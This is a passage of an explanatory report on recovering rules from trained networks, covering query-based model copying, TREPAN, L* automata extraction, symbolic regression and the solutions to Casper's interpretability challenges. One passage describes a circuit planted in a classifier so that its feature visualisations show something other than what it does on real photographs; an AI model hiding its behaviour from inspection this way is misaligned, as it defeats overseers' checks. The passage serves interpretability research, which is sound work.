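In most copying, the examiner queries the network on a collection of inputs and trains a new network on the answers. The examiner cannot recover the exact weights from queries, because rescaling or reordering the neurons changes the weights without changing any output. The best possible result is therefore functional equivalence, where the copy gives the same output as the original on every input, and a copy trained on answers tends to fall short of that.

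To measure the shortfall, Jagielski and colleagues compared networks trained on the same labelled clothing pictures. Two runs with different random starting weights and a different order of examples agreed on 93.4% of test images and about 60% of random inputs. Fixing both sources of randomness raised test agreement only to 93.7%, because small numerical differences in the graphics hardware remained. On the images where runs disagree, the label depends on chance details of training that someone copying the network can't reproduce.

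However, an examiner who has plenty of unlabelled inputs, as the entrants in Casper's digit contest did, can train a copy with few queries. On a standard set of small colour photographs, ordinary training with 250 queries gave 53.6% fidelity. Adding a technique that also uses the unlabelled photographs raised this to 88.8%.

A copy of the network is useful even though, as the toy network showed, a perfect copy is still not a rule. Queries to a copy are free and unlimited, and some analyses need a great many. In one experiment, Tramèr and colleagues wanted to reconstruct the typical input for each of 40 classes in a face classifier. Working directly on the original would have taken about 800,000 queries to it, while making a copy and working on that took only 41,216.

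The examiner can also inspect a copy's weights, but how much they reveal about the original depends on how the examiner made the copy. Extraction through kinks recovers the original's neurons, up to scale and order. A copy trained on the original's answers may compute the same function by a different mechanism, as the XOR networks showed, so its internals are evidence only about the function.

### Decision trees

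A decision tree classifies an input by a series of tests, such as "is the blood pressure above 140?", with each result leading to another test or to a label. When a tree is grown from data, each test splits the examples, leaving fewer for choosing the next one. With about 270 patients, four rounds of even splits leave about 17 in each branch, too few to choose a fifth test reliably. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) avoids this shortage with an algorithm, TREPAN, that generates new examples and queries the network for their labels.

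1. Replace the labels of the training examples with the network's outputs.
2. Choose which leaf (end point) of the tree to split next, by multiplying the share of inputs that reach it by the share of those on which the tree disagrees with the network. A leaf that 10% of inputs reach, with 50% disagreement, scores 0.05 and goes ahead of one that 40% reach with 10% disagreement, which scores 0.04.
3. Generate random inputs that satisfy every test on the path to that leaf, until it has at least 1,000 examples, and query the network on them.
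4. Pick the test that best separates the labels. Then try widening it into an "m-of-n" test, such as "at least two of these three conditions hold".
5. Stop splitting a leaf once it is 95% certain that at least 95% of its inputs share a label. Stop altogether at 15 tests.

Craven and Shavlik compared the results with trees that a standard program, C4.5, grew from the data alone.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
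|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (DNA that starts gene activity) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees were smaller and more accurate than C4.5's on every task. On protein-coding DNA, they averaged 10 tests, against 155 for C4.5's. On the promoter task, TREPAN's tree disagreed with the network on about one example in seven, although its accuracy was only three points lower. With two classes, those figures imply that the tree was right where the network was wrong on about 5.7% of examples, and wrong where the network was right on about 8.7%. Accuracy and agreement with the network therefore need to be scored separately.

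The method assumes that a short series of tests on individual input features can express the rule. This assumption suits medical records better than images, where a single pixel means little. TREPAN also draws each feature of a generated input separately, so it can produce combinations that never occur in reality and choose tests to fit the network's behaviour on them. *Understanding Time-Series Networks* later applied TREPAN to a network that predicted the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark, and the extracted tree matched the network's accuracy.

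If the hidden model is a decision tree, an examiner can sometimes recover it exactly. Tramèr and colleagues used the confidence score that came with each label to recognise which leaf an input had reached. Starting from one input, they varied each feature to find the range of values that led to the same leaf, then tried values outside that range to reach new leaves. Recovering one tree trained on credit data took 1,150 queries.

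### State machines

Some rules apply to sequences, such as "accept any string of 0s and 1s that doesn't contain 000". A deterministic finite automaton expresses such a rule as a fixed set of states, some of which count as "accept". Each symbol in the string moves the automaton from one state to the next. Angluin's L\* algorithm (1987) learns these automata from two kinds of query. A membership query obtains the label of one string. An equivalence query checks a proposed automaton and returns a counterexample if it is wrong.

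On the "no 000" rule, L\* begins with the empty string, "0" and "1". All three are accepted, so it proposes a one-state machine that accepts everything. The counterexample is "000". L\* then appends the endings of "000" to the strings it has and checks which results are accepted. Adding "00" to the empty string gives an accepted string, but adding it to "0" gives a rejected one, so the empty string and "0" must lead to different states even though both are accepted. Repeating this produces a four-state machine that matches the rule. One state is for strings that contain 000, and the other three are for strings that don't and end in no 0s, one 0 or two 0s.

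*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) applies L\* to recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and update a list of numbers called the hidden state. A membership query only requires running the network on a string. Equivalence queries are harder, because nobody can compare the network with the automaton on infinitely many strings.

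The researchers approximate the check by dividing the hidden states into a few regions and treating each region as a state of a second, rough automaton. When the two automata disagree on a string, running the network on that string shows which is wrong. If L\*'s proposed automaton is wrong, the string is a counterexample. If the rough automaton is wrong, the algorithm divides a region more finely and tries again. This step needs access to the network's hidden states as well as its outputs.

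Extraction took under two seconds for each of seven standard test languages, and the automaton was correct every time. In a harder set of 54 networks trained on random automata, 36 extractions recovered exactly the language used to label the training data.

A comparison on balanced brackets shows how much the choice of queries matters. The network had to accept strings of letters and brackets in which every opening bracket has a matching closing one. Random sampling seldom finds a deeply nested string, since "((()))" is just one of about 480 million strings of length six over those 28 symbols. Within 400 seconds, L\* with random counterexamples produced an automaton that handled nesting to depth 2 and matched the network on 87.12% of its training strings. With counterexamples from the rough automaton, L\* produced one that handled nesting to depth 8 and matched the network on 99.98%.

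The method assumes that a limited number of states can express the rule, so its automaton can't capture balanced brackets at every depth, which would require unlimited memory. One of the later counterexamples was an unbalanced string that the network accepted, so the network hadn't fully learned the rule either.

Another network had learned to recognise simple email addresses with 100% accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds the search found that the network also accepted "25.net". L\* eventually proposed an automaton with 134 states, which agreed with the training labels at a rate close to chance. From these results, an examiner who already suspected the email rule would have learned that the network doesn't follow it, but one with no idea of the rule would have had only the automaton, without a description of the rule.

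L\* tests every symbol in every state, which is impossible when there are infinitely many symbols. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) handles very large and infinite alphabets by learning from recorded runs instead of chosen queries. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) uses a simpler construction that gives the automaton one state for each hidden state the network reaches, so sequences that lead to the same hidden state share an automaton state.

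Transformers have no single hidden state that they update symbol by symbol, so Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, sorted their activations into clusters and treated the clusters as states. The training sequences came from a process with four hidden states and known probabilities of moving between them. When the symbols made the current state easy to infer, the probabilities recovered from the trained transformer had an average error of 0.114 (measured as KL divergence, where 0 is perfect), only slightly better than the 0.120 from an untrained one. Shuffling the states gave an error of 0.379. Training helped more when the symbols were moderately ambiguous, with an error of 0.221 against 0.271 for the untrained network. When the symbols were very ambiguous, recovery was no better than chance. A state machine read from activations can therefore reflect structure in the input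 instead of anything the network has learned, and repeating the analysis on an untrained network is an easy way to check for this.

### Formulas

Symbolic regression searches for an equation that fits a set of numbers. A typical program keeps a population of candidate formulas, combines and alters them at random, and retains those that are accurate and short. The search becomes impractical with many variables because the number of possible formulas grows exponentially.

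Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, make it manageable by fitting formulas to parts of a network. They trained networks to predict how particles accelerate in simulations with known forces, such as gravity and springs. One component of each network takes a pair of particles and outputs a list of numbers called a message. The network adds up the messages arriving at each particle, and a second component turns the total into an acceleration. This layout mirrors Newtonian physics, in which the forces from other particles add up and the total, divided by mass, gives the acceleration. The procedure has four steps:

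1. Train the network with a penalty on large messages, so that it uses as few numbers as possible.
2. Record the inputs and outputs of each component.
3. Run symbolic regression on each component separately.
4. Put the formulas in place of the components and readjust their constants to fit the data.

If two components each have a billion candidate formulas, a joint search covers 10¹⁸ combinations, while separate searches cover about 10⁹ formulas each.

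The researchers recovered the correct force laws. Before fitting any formula, they checked how much of the variation in the messages the true forces could explain. Without the penalty, the forces explained at most 3.6% in any of eight simulations. With it, they explained at least 97.7% in six simulations but less than 0.5% in the two with electric charges. Limiting the messages to two or three numbers, to match the dimensions of the simulation, gave at least 94.7% in all eight.

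The networks trained without the penalty also learned to predict acceleration, but their messages weren't readable as forces. The method may therefore fail on a finished network, because an examiner can't go back and add the penalty. Even in the successful cases, the messages were a rotated version of the forces, with each number mixing the horizontal and vertical parts, because the network could undo any rotation later.

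The extracted formulas predicted more accurately than the networks on data unlike the training set. To do so, they had to disagree with the networks, so their higher accuracy came with lower fidelity. This is useful for finding the law behind the labels, but it makes the formulas a misleading guide to what the network will do.

*SymTorch* (2026) turns the approach into general software. Its tests again recovered force laws, as well as exact solutions of the heat equation and other physical systems. Formulas also replaced some layers inside language models, and the models performed better than with those layers removed, which is a low standard. A formula that approximates one layer is still far from a rule for the whole model's behaviour.

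### Choosing queries, and what they can miss

Choosing queries has the greatest advantage over sampling them at random when the examiner already has two inputs with different labels. Bisection can then locate a threshold between 0 and 1 to within 0.001 in ten queries, while random queries would need about 2,000 to leave a gap that narrow on average. If one label is rare enough, the examiner won't find an example of it and can't start bisecting.

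Jagielski and colleagues prove that a network with a hidden layer of 3k neurons can output zero on all but a tiny fraction of inputs. With 256 possible values per input and k = 5, fifteen neurons are enough to confine the exception to about one input in a trillion. In the worst case, the examiner must try about a trillion inputs to find it. Reading the weights doesn't remove the difficulty completely, because deciding whether two known networks compute the same function is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known.

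*Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) shows how many queries, or probes, are enough to identify a network of known architecture. No finite number is enough for ReLU networks, because three hidden neurons can produce a narrow spike that fits between any two probes. Networks built from smooth functions, such as the logistic function above, can't produce such a spike without changing the output elsewhere. Almost any set of 2q + 1 probes identifies the function computed by one of these smooth networks, where q is the number of weights and biases.

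Fewer probes are needed if the hidden activations are visible too. For almost all networks whose activation function is also reversible, one more probe than the width of the widest layer is then enough, counting the inputs as a layer. The textbook digit network described earlier has 784 inputs and a total of 11,935 weights and biases. If its neurons are logistic, the theorem for outputs alone gives 23,871 probes, and the one for hidden activations gives 785.

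The reason is that the calculation at the start of this section can be repeated at every neuron. Taking the log-odds of each activation recovers the neuron's weighted sum, which has 785 unknowns for a neuron with 784 weights and a bias. An examiner who sees only the network's outputs has to solve for all the layers at once. The theorem guarantees that no other function of the same architecture fits the answers, but it doesn't give a way to compute the right one.

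For ReLU networks, the researchers aim only for a copy that is probably close to the original on typical inputs. If the examiner sees only outputs, the number of random probes that guarantees this grows in proportion to Lq ln q for a network of L layers. It grows in proportion to q ln q if the examiner also sees the hidden activations, so seeing them helps more in deeper networks.

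## Reading a rule from weights and activations: the image-classifier challenge

An examiner with the weights can record every hidden activation for any input, but still has to infer the rule from those activations. The winning entry in Casper's digit contest describes one way to do this, from the first plot to an answer that Casper confirmed, but omits the failed attempts.

### The terms of the contest

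Casper announced the contest in February 2023 as a test for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. He writes in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* that much of the field's progress had come on cherry-picked models and tasks, and he wanted problems that entrants had not chosen themselves. He set two, the digit classifier and a transformer that classifies pairs of numbers. To win either, an entrant had to submit the program that assigned the labels and a justified explanation of the network's mechanism. Entrants could use any tool, and could work out the labelling rule before looking for the mechanism.

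The digit rule gave each label to about half of the images. Casper revealed the network's test accuracy and said that one sentence could describe the rule. He also supplied a picture of a handwritten 1 from the collection, saying only that it might help.

Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn started on both problems at a hackathon and published their solution to the image-classifier problem in May 2023. Casper and the researcher Neel Nanda later donated $1,500 to charity as the prize for both problems.

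### One direction in a layer of 200 neurons

According to *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges*, the network has two convolutional layers, which reduce each image to 400 numbers. A layer of 200 neurons follows, and then two logits, z₀ and z₁, one for each label. The network's answer is whichever label has the larger logit, so only the difference matters:

z₁ − z₀ = Σ(w₁ᵢ − w₀ᵢ)aᵢ + (b₁ − b₀)

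Here aᵢ is the activation of neuron i, and w₁ᵢ and w₀ᵢ are its weights towards the two logits. If a neuron had weights of 0.3 and −0.2, each unit of its activation would add 0.5 to the logit difference. The 200 weight differences define a direction in the space of activations, and the label depends only on how far an image's activations extend in that direction. This fully explains the last layer, so the remaining task was to find out what the 200 neurons respond to.

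The solvers next used principal component analysis (PCA). Each image is a point in a 200-dimensional space, with one coordinate per neuron. PCA finds the direction in which the points are most spread out, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on. The first two components accounted for roughly 90% of the variation, so a two-dimensional plot preserved most of it.

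The points in that plot formed a V, with nearly every image on one of its two straight arms. Class 0 images lay in the corner where the arms meet, and class 1 images lay further out on both arms. Two groups of neurons that are rarely active on the same image should produce this shape, because activity in each group moves a point along a different line, and images that activate neither group stay where the lines meet. The PCA axes run across and up the V rather than along its arms, so the solvers used a quick linear regression to find the directions of the arms.

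They also noticed that every neuron with a significant effect pushed the answer towards class 1, although one would normally expect some neurons in a two-class network to favour each class. Class 0 appeared to be the default answer when none of these neurons fired.

### Pictures of what a neuron responds to

To find out what the arms stood for, the solvers used feature visualisation, which searches for an image that strongly activates a chosen part of a network. *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes the standard procedure:

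1. Start from random noise.
2. Calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the chosen neuron's activation.
3. Move every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation.
4. Repeat until a pattern emerges.

This is the same kind of calculation as training, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes. Without constraints, it tends to produce noisy, high-frequency patterns that excite the neuron but never occur in real images. Two common ways to reduce these are blurring the image at each step and randomly shifting and rotating it, which favours patterns that still excite the neuron after the image moves.

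The alternative is to search the data for the images that activate the neuron most. These images are real and varied, but they may contain things that merely appear alongside whatever the neuron responds to. A single optimised image can also mislead. In one example from *Feature Visualization*, the optimised image for a neuron seemed to show the tops of dogs' heads. A more varied set of optimised images suggested that the neuron responded mostly to fur texture, and the real images that activated it included a spoon of similar texture and colour.

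Heimersheim and Hobbhahn first made pictures for the output direction, the principal components and the arms, but these weren't clear. For the output direction, this is unsurprising in hindsight, because two opposite kinds of image both raise it. They then made a picture for each of the 200 neurons and saw two main types, a bright "1" and the negative of a "1". Neurons of the first type made up the right arm of the V, and those of the second type made up the left arm.

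Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, show why such visualisations need checking. They added a six-unit circuit to a standard photograph classifier so that one of the circuit's units responded to feathers in photographs, but its visualisation showed a doughnut. One unit in the circuit distinguished photographs from the synthetic images produced during visualisation and switched the circuit between the two behaviours. Scrambling the visualisations of the whole last layer in this way reduced the classifier's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

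Geirhos and colleagues also found that ordinary networks process visualisations largely along different paths from natural images. A clear visualisation therefore doesn't prove what a neuron does with real data, even in a network like Casper's, which nobody had tampered with. The solvers used their visualisations to form guesses, which they tested by other means.

### From detectors to a criterion

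The solvers first ran the hint image through the network and added it to the plot. It landed further out on the right arm than any other image. The furthest image on the left arm was a 0, which did not help them. Eventually they tried the hint's negative, made by subtracting each pixel value from 1, and this "anti-1" matched the direction of the left arm perfectly.

They now had two groups of detectors but no rule that somebody could apply without the network. They searched for one by trial and error, scoring each candidate formula with two plots. A histogram showed whether the formula's values separated the network's two labels cleanly, and a scatter plot showed how tightly those values followed the first principal component. The histogram was closer to the contest's goal, but the scatter plot made it easier to improve a guess step by step because it showed whether a new formula was slightly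 better or worse than the last.

The formula that worked best was a dot product, which multiplies two images pixel by pixel and adds up the results. If x is the digit and c is the hint, the similarity to the "1" minus the similarity to the anti-1 is

Σxc − Σx(1 − c) = 2Σx(c − ½)

so comparing a digit with both templates is the same as taking one dot product with the hint minus a uniform grey. The recovered rule is:

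**class 0 if −17305 < Σx(c − ½) < −7762, and class 1 otherwise**

An image that strongly resembles either template is therefore in class 1. The summary at the top of the solvers' post mistakenly gives class 0 for both cases, but the rest of the post matches this rule. Of the 60,000 images, about 17,000 get label 1 for resembling the "1", about 14,000 get label 1 for resembling the anti-1, and the remaining 29,000 or so get label 0.

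Sums this large are possible only if the digit's pixels run from 0 to 255 while the hint's run from 0 to 1. Dividing the thresholds by 255 and doubling them converts them to full pixels. The rule then assigns class 0 if the ink outside the hint's stroke minus the ink on it is between about 61 and 136 pixels. A thick 0 has a lot of ink but little in the middle, which would explain why one was at the end of the anti-1 arm.

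The plain version also shows that "similar to a 1" is a loose description, because any digit with less than 61 pixels' worth of ink gets label 1 whatever its shape, and so does a blank image.

The rule agreed with the network on 96.2% of images. The solvers doubted that any other simple rule would do much better, since the true one would match the network on only 95.58% of the test images. Judging by the class sizes, they probably scored their rule on the training set, so the two percentages are only loosely comparable.

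### Why switching neurons off gave the wrong answer

A rule that matches the outputs could still be wrong about the mechanism. The solvers had sorted the 200 neurons into 48 "1" detectors, 31 anti-1 detectors and 121 that they considered useless. To test this sorting by ablation, they first set the activations of each group of detectors to zero. Zeroing the anti-1 detectors moved almost every image to class 1, although removing a group that supports class 1 should have had the opposite effect.

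The cause was that zero was not these neurons' resting level. When the anti-1 detectors detected nothing, their contribution was well below zero, so setting them to zero raised it. Some invented figures show the effect. Suppose that the answer is class 1 whenever the two groups' contributions add up to more than zero:

| Image | "1" group | Anti-1 group | Total | Anti-1 group set to 0 | Anti-1 group set to its minimum, −4 |
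|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither template | 1 | −4 | −3, class 0 | 1, class 1 | −3, class 0 |
| Resembles the anti-1 | 1 | 5 | 6, class 1 | 1, class 1 | −3, class 0 |

Setting the group to zero affects only the image it should leave unchanged. Setting each neuron to its lowest value across all images gives the right result in both rows.

(One detail of the real network remains puzzling. The solvers' description puts a ReLU after this layer, which would make negative activations impossible, and they don't explain the discrepancy.)

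When the solvers repeated the test with minimum values, the results matched their hypothesis. They split the images into those closer to the "1" and those closer to the anti-1. On the anti-1 side, ablating the anti-1 detectors cut agreement with the original labels to about 50%, while ablating the "1" detectors had hardly any effect. The pattern was reversed on the other side. One would expect agreement of about 50% if every image on a given side fell back to class 0, because about half of them were already in class 0.

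### Causal scrubbing

The solvers used causal scrubbing for their most demanding test, a method that the AI safety research group Redwood Research published in 2022. A hypothesis about a network's mechanism implies that many activations are interchangeable. Causal scrubbing swaps as many of these activations as possible at once and measures how much of the network's performance remains.

Redwood's introductory example is a network that receives three numbers. The hypothesis is that part A checks whether the first number is above 3, part B checks whether the second is, the output depends on whether either check succeeds, and part C is irrelevant. Take the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4). If the hypothesis is right, A's activation on the second input can replace its activation on the first without harm, because 5 and 8 are both above 3. B's activation can't, because 6 is above 3 and 0 isn't.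 C's activation can come from any input.

Redwood Research argues that when people say part of a network "doesn't matter", they usually mean that its activation carries no relevant information about the current input, not that the network would work equally well without it. Replacing the activation with its value on another real input tests this, because it keeps the activation in its usual range and breaks only its connection to the current input. Replacing it with zero, or with an average over the data, can push the network into states it never reaches in normal use.

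Heimersheim and Hobbhahn applied the method to all 200 neurons together:

- Each of the 121 useless neurons received its activation from a random image.
- A "1" detector that should be inactive received its activation from another image on which it should be inactive.
- A "1" detector that should be active received its activation from an image with nearly the same dot product.
- The anti-1 detectors followed the same two rules on their own side.

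Causal scrubbing strictly permits a swap only when the hypothesis gives two inputs exactly the same value. The dot product varies continuously, so the solvers allowed a tolerance and tried values from 0.01% to 10%. With tolerances of up to about 1%, between 93% and 94% of the network's labels stayed the same. With larger tolerances, fewer than 93% did.

Redwood's own explanations scored lower than the solvers' 94% agreement. Its explanation of a network that checks whether brackets balance preserved between 72% and 88% of the network's performance, depending on how specific the hypothesis was. Its first explanation of how a small language model continues repeated text preserved 35%, and a refined one 86%. But a bracket score of zero corresponds to performance with shuffled labels, whereas random answers in a two-class task with equal classes agree about half the time. If 50% agreement counts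 as zero, the solvers' 94% becomes 88%. That figure is still only roughly comparable with the bracket scores, because Redwood measured loss rather than label agreement.

It is also unclear how high a score should be. One of the method's developers later wrote that they were confused about what the numbers meant, and that a score around 95% would have made it plausible that an explanation was basically correct. The solvers estimated that about 6% of the network's behaviour did not fit their hypothesis.

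### Why the true rule looked different

After the contest, Casper disclosed that his program had used L1 distance, not a dot product. It summed the absolute pixel differences between each digit and the hint image, then gave small and large sums label 1 and medium sums label 0. He still accepted the solution as correct, and this report's own derivation, given below, shows why.

Suppose that every pixel of the hint c is either 0 or 1, and that the digit's pixels x lie between 0 and 1. Where c is 0, the difference |x − c| is x. Where c is 1, it is 1 − x. The expression c − 2x(c − ½) gives the right value in both cases, so adding up over all the pixels gives

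Σ|x − c| = Σc − 2Σx(c − ½)

For a four-pixel hint (0, 1, 1, 0) and a digit (0.2, 0.9, 0.5, 0), the distance on the left is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.5 + 0 = 0.8. On the right, Σc is 2 and the dot product is −0.1 + 0.45 + 0.25 − 0 = 0.6, which gives 2 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.8.

Σc is the same for every digit, so the distance is a constant minus twice the solvers' dot product. A medium distance therefore always corresponds to a medium dot product, and with matching thresholds the two programs assign identical labels.

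The real hint has some grey pixels, and the formula is inexact only where the digit is grey too. At each of those pixels, it overstates the difference by 2 × (the smaller value) × (1 − the larger value), which is at most ½. This can change a label only when a digit is already close to a threshold.

The same algebra explains the anti-1. For a black-and-white hint, a digit's distance from the negative is 784 minus its distance from the hint, so a digit far from the hint is close to the negative. Casper's program needed no second template, and the solvers' anti-1 was another way of describing large distances from the hint.

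It also shows that the network had an easier task than the word "distance" implies. The labels depend on a single weighted sum of the pixels, S = Σx(c − ½), and on whether S falls inside a band. Two neurons could compute that:

- ReLU(S + 7762), which is active only above the band;
- ReLU(−17305 − S), which is active only below it.

The first neuron's weights would form a picture of a "1", and the second neuron's weights would form its negative. The trained network had the same arrangement spread over 79 neurons.

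The solvers recovered the labelling function almost exactly but described it with a different program from the one Casper wrote. None of the tests on the network could have distinguished the two programs. Redwood Research note that causal scrubbing can't separate two features that are perfectly correlated on the data, and that it won't detect the error if someone mistakes one of two highly correlated features for the other. L1 distance and the dot product are such a pair.

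### How hard the problem was

Casper called the result a clear win for mechanistic interpretability because the network had developed a coherent mechanism on a task that nobody had selected for that purpose. He had expected the problem to remain unsolved for longer. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn, who describe themselves as somewhat experienced, wrote in their follow-up post, *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges*, that the basic solution took them about 24 working hours. The interventions, causal scrubbing and write-ups for the two problems took another couple of days. Several other people who tried one or both problems told Casper that they were stuck.

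Casper reports that the hint allowed one person to find the labelling function just by playing with the model, without examining its internals. He regretted including it, although he was confident that the winners would have succeeded anyway. That is plausible, because the neuron visualisations had already shown them a "1" and its negative. But both the formula and the test with the anti-1 used the hint's exact pixels, and a template estimated from striped visualisations would have been less accurate. The contest is therefore better evidence that white-box methods can explain a mechanism than that they are needed to find a simple rule.

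Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, later recovered the template without images or a hint, but from a different network. They trained one with a bilinear layer, in which each hidden unit multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs instead of applying a ReLU. The difference between such a network's two logits can be rewritten as

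λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

where each v is a pattern of pixels (an eigenvector), each λ is its importance (an eigenvalue), and both can be calculated from the weights alone. One large positive term dominated, and its pattern resembled the target "1". Because the term is squared, it is large for digits that match either the pattern or its negative.

A bilinear layer with a bias suits this task unusually well because it can compute the required square directly. The solvers' band is centred at −12,533.5, so their rule is equivalent to assigning class 1 when (S + 12,533.5)² exceeds 4,771.5². Pearce and colleagues found that biases helped the network greatly. They also describe the labels in terms of cosine similarity, which, unlike L1 distance, ignores how heavily a digit is inked, so their task may not have been quite the same as Casper's.

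Their method doesn't work on Casper's original network. An entrant could have trained a bilinear copy on that network's outputs and read the template from the copy, but would still have had to find the original network's mechanism.

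## A network that fits the labels without the rule: the transformer challenge

Casper's second problem had the same terms as the digit contest, but this time the solvers explained most of what the network did without finding the program that generated its labels.

### The secret program

The network takes two whole numbers, x and y, each from 0 to 112, and outputs a label of 0 or 1. Casper trained it on half of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. It correctly labels about 97% of the other half and 98.6% of all pairs, so it gets roughly 180 wrong. Entrants got a picture showing the correct label of every pair, so only the program that generated the labels was secret.

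Casper published the program after the contest. It keeps a running score, z:

1. Start with z = 0.
2. If x² < 200√y, add 3.
3. If y² < 600√x, subtract 2.
4. Calculate x^1.5, drop the fraction, and take the remainder after dividing by 8. Subtract 5 from the remainder and add the result to z.
5. If y < 133 − x and z < −3, add 5.5.
6. Output 0 if z is negative and 1 otherwise.

For x = 30, x^1.5 is 164.3, and 164 leaves a remainder of 4, so step 4 adds −1. Two pairs in that row work out as follows:

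| Step | y = 10 | y = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Is 900 < 200√y? | No (632), z = 0 | Yes (1,265), z = 3 |
| Is y² < 3,286? | Yes, z = −2 | Yes, z = 1 |
| Add −1 | z = −3 | z = 0 |
| Is y < 103 and z < −3? | No, z = −3 | No, z = 0 |
| Label | 0 | 1 |

The label changes once 200√y exceeds 900, or when y exceeds 20.25, so the row is 0 up to y = 20 and 1 from y = 21.

Step 4 depends only on x and can make neighbouring rows completely different. The remainder is 7 for x = 73 and 4 for x = 74, so row 73 is all 1s and row 74 is all 0s. In a picture of the labels, this produces irregular horizontal bars, which the other tests cut along two curves and a straight line.

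### Two filters joined by AND

The transformer represents each of the 113 possible inputs as a learned list of 128 numbers, called an embedding, so it doesn't receive an input such as 30 as a quantity. It computes the answer at a third position, which always holds the same symbol. Eight attention heads copy information from x and y to that position, using weights that vary with the input. A layer of 1,024 ReLU neurons then processes the result, and a final step produces two logits.

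Heimersheim and Hobbhahn first fixed every head's attention weights at their average over all pairs. The simplified network gave the same answer as the full one on 92.9% of pairs. It was much easier to analyse, because the 128 numbers at the third position were now the sum of a constant, a contribution from x and a contribution from y.

Principal component analysis then identified two directions in this 128-dimensional space, α and β. Straight boundaries in the plane they span reproduced 97.4% of the full network's labels, using only values computed before the ReLU neurons.

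A pair's position along α is one number for x plus one number for y. The pair passes the α filter if this sum exceeds a threshold, and the β filter works the same way. The ReLU neurons compute the AND of the two filters, so the label is 1 only when a pair passes both. For example, suppose the α threshold is 0 and a row contributes −2 to α. Only values of y that contribute more than 2 pass the α filter. If the contributions rise with y, the left part of the row fails and the right part passes. The filters require four lists of numbers, two for x and two for y. They matched the simplified network on 97.9% of pairs and the full network on 91.5%.

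The solvers tested this account with causal scrubbing, swapping in activations from other pairs. For the full network, the results were:

| What they replaced | Score |
|---|---|
| Every direction except α and β | 97.1% |
| Every direction except the main three | 99.3% |
| All but α and β, plus α and β values swapped between pairs on the same side of the threshold | 94.1% |
| All but α and β, plus α wherever the pair fails β | 96.6% |
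| All but α and β, plus β wherever the pair fails α | 96.2% |
| Everything the two-filter account allows | 94.1% |

They label the scores in this table as accuracy against the true labels, with an expected maximum of 98.6%, but one entry exceeds that. Their summary instead describes the scores as agreement with the unaltered network, which makes more sense. They attribute one or two points of the loss to ignoring the third direction, and another two or three to treating the filters as strictly pass or fail.

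The lists behind the filters are jagged and contain no visible formula. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn concluded that the network had memorised its training labels in compressed form and interpolated the rest. In their view, it had never learned the labelling function, so the network did not contain the program.

A rough calculation supports them. Over the 113 rows, the program's label changes about 90 times as y increases. With half of the pairs in the training set, there is on average one untrained pair between each change and the nearest trained pair on either side. Filling in each row from its trained labels would therefore leave about 180 pairs uncertain. Guessing those at random would give about 90 mistakes, or 99.3% accuracy, which is higher than the network's. High accuracy on this task is therefore not evidence that a network has found the program.

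The same calculation suggests why the network learned the horizontal bars well but made mistakes near the curved boundaries, a question Casper said the solution left open. About 56 training labels show whether a row is mostly 0s or 1s, but only the few nearest a boundary show exactly where it falls.

### Row patterns and cutoffs

Rick Goldstein, who posts on the forum LessWrong as RGRGRG, thought the network did contain a coherent algorithm. His analysis, *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2* (2023), starts from the observation that every row of the true labels follows one of six patterns. A row is all 0s, all 1s, 0s then 1s, 1s then 0s, or either label with a band of the other in the middle. The pattern and its cutoffs determine the whole row. For example, row 30 is "0s then 1s, cutoff 20.5", and row 16 is "0s, 1s, 0s, cutoffs 1.5 and 48.5".

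ReLU neurons can implement a cutoff directly. For row 30, one neuron could compute ReLU(y − 20.5) and push the answer towards 1, while another computes ReLU(20.5 − y) and pushes it towards 0. At y = 40, the first neuron outputs 19.5 and the second outputs 0. At y = 10, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs 10.5.

Goldstein found four main families of neurons in the trained network. One pushes towards 1 on the right of a row, one towards 1 across the whole row, one towards 0 on the left, and one towards 0 on the right. The pattern in row 16, for example, comes from a push towards 1 everywhere and stronger pushes towards 0 at both ends. He picked one neuron from each family, switched off the other 1,020, and left out everything that bypasses the neurons. The sum of the four matched the full network's label on 98.7% of pairs, though it did poorly on rows with two cutoffs.

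He also found structure in the attention heads, where the first solvers had expected only noise. When he let some heads vary normally and fixed the rest at their averages, agreement with the full network changed as follows:

| Heads allowed to vary | Agreement |
|---|---|
| None | 92.9% |
| Head 4 | 95.4% |
| Head 2 | 97.1% |
| Heads 2 and 4 | 98.9% |
| Any one of the other six | 92.9% to 93.3% |

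Based on position alone, head 2 is the only head that attends more to y than to x. Goldstein also trained linear classifiers to recover x and y from the third position after attention. They recovered x every time, which he found surprisingly high, but y only 78% of the time. His working explanation is that attention passes on x intact but only a noisy version of y, so the network has the exact row but only an approximate position along it.

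### Whether the two accounts conflict

The accounts disagree about attention, and here Goldstein has the better evidence. Fixing all eight heads changes 7.1% of the network's answers, and restoring two of them reduces that to 1.1%. If the variation in attention were only noise, it wouldn't be concentrated in two heads.

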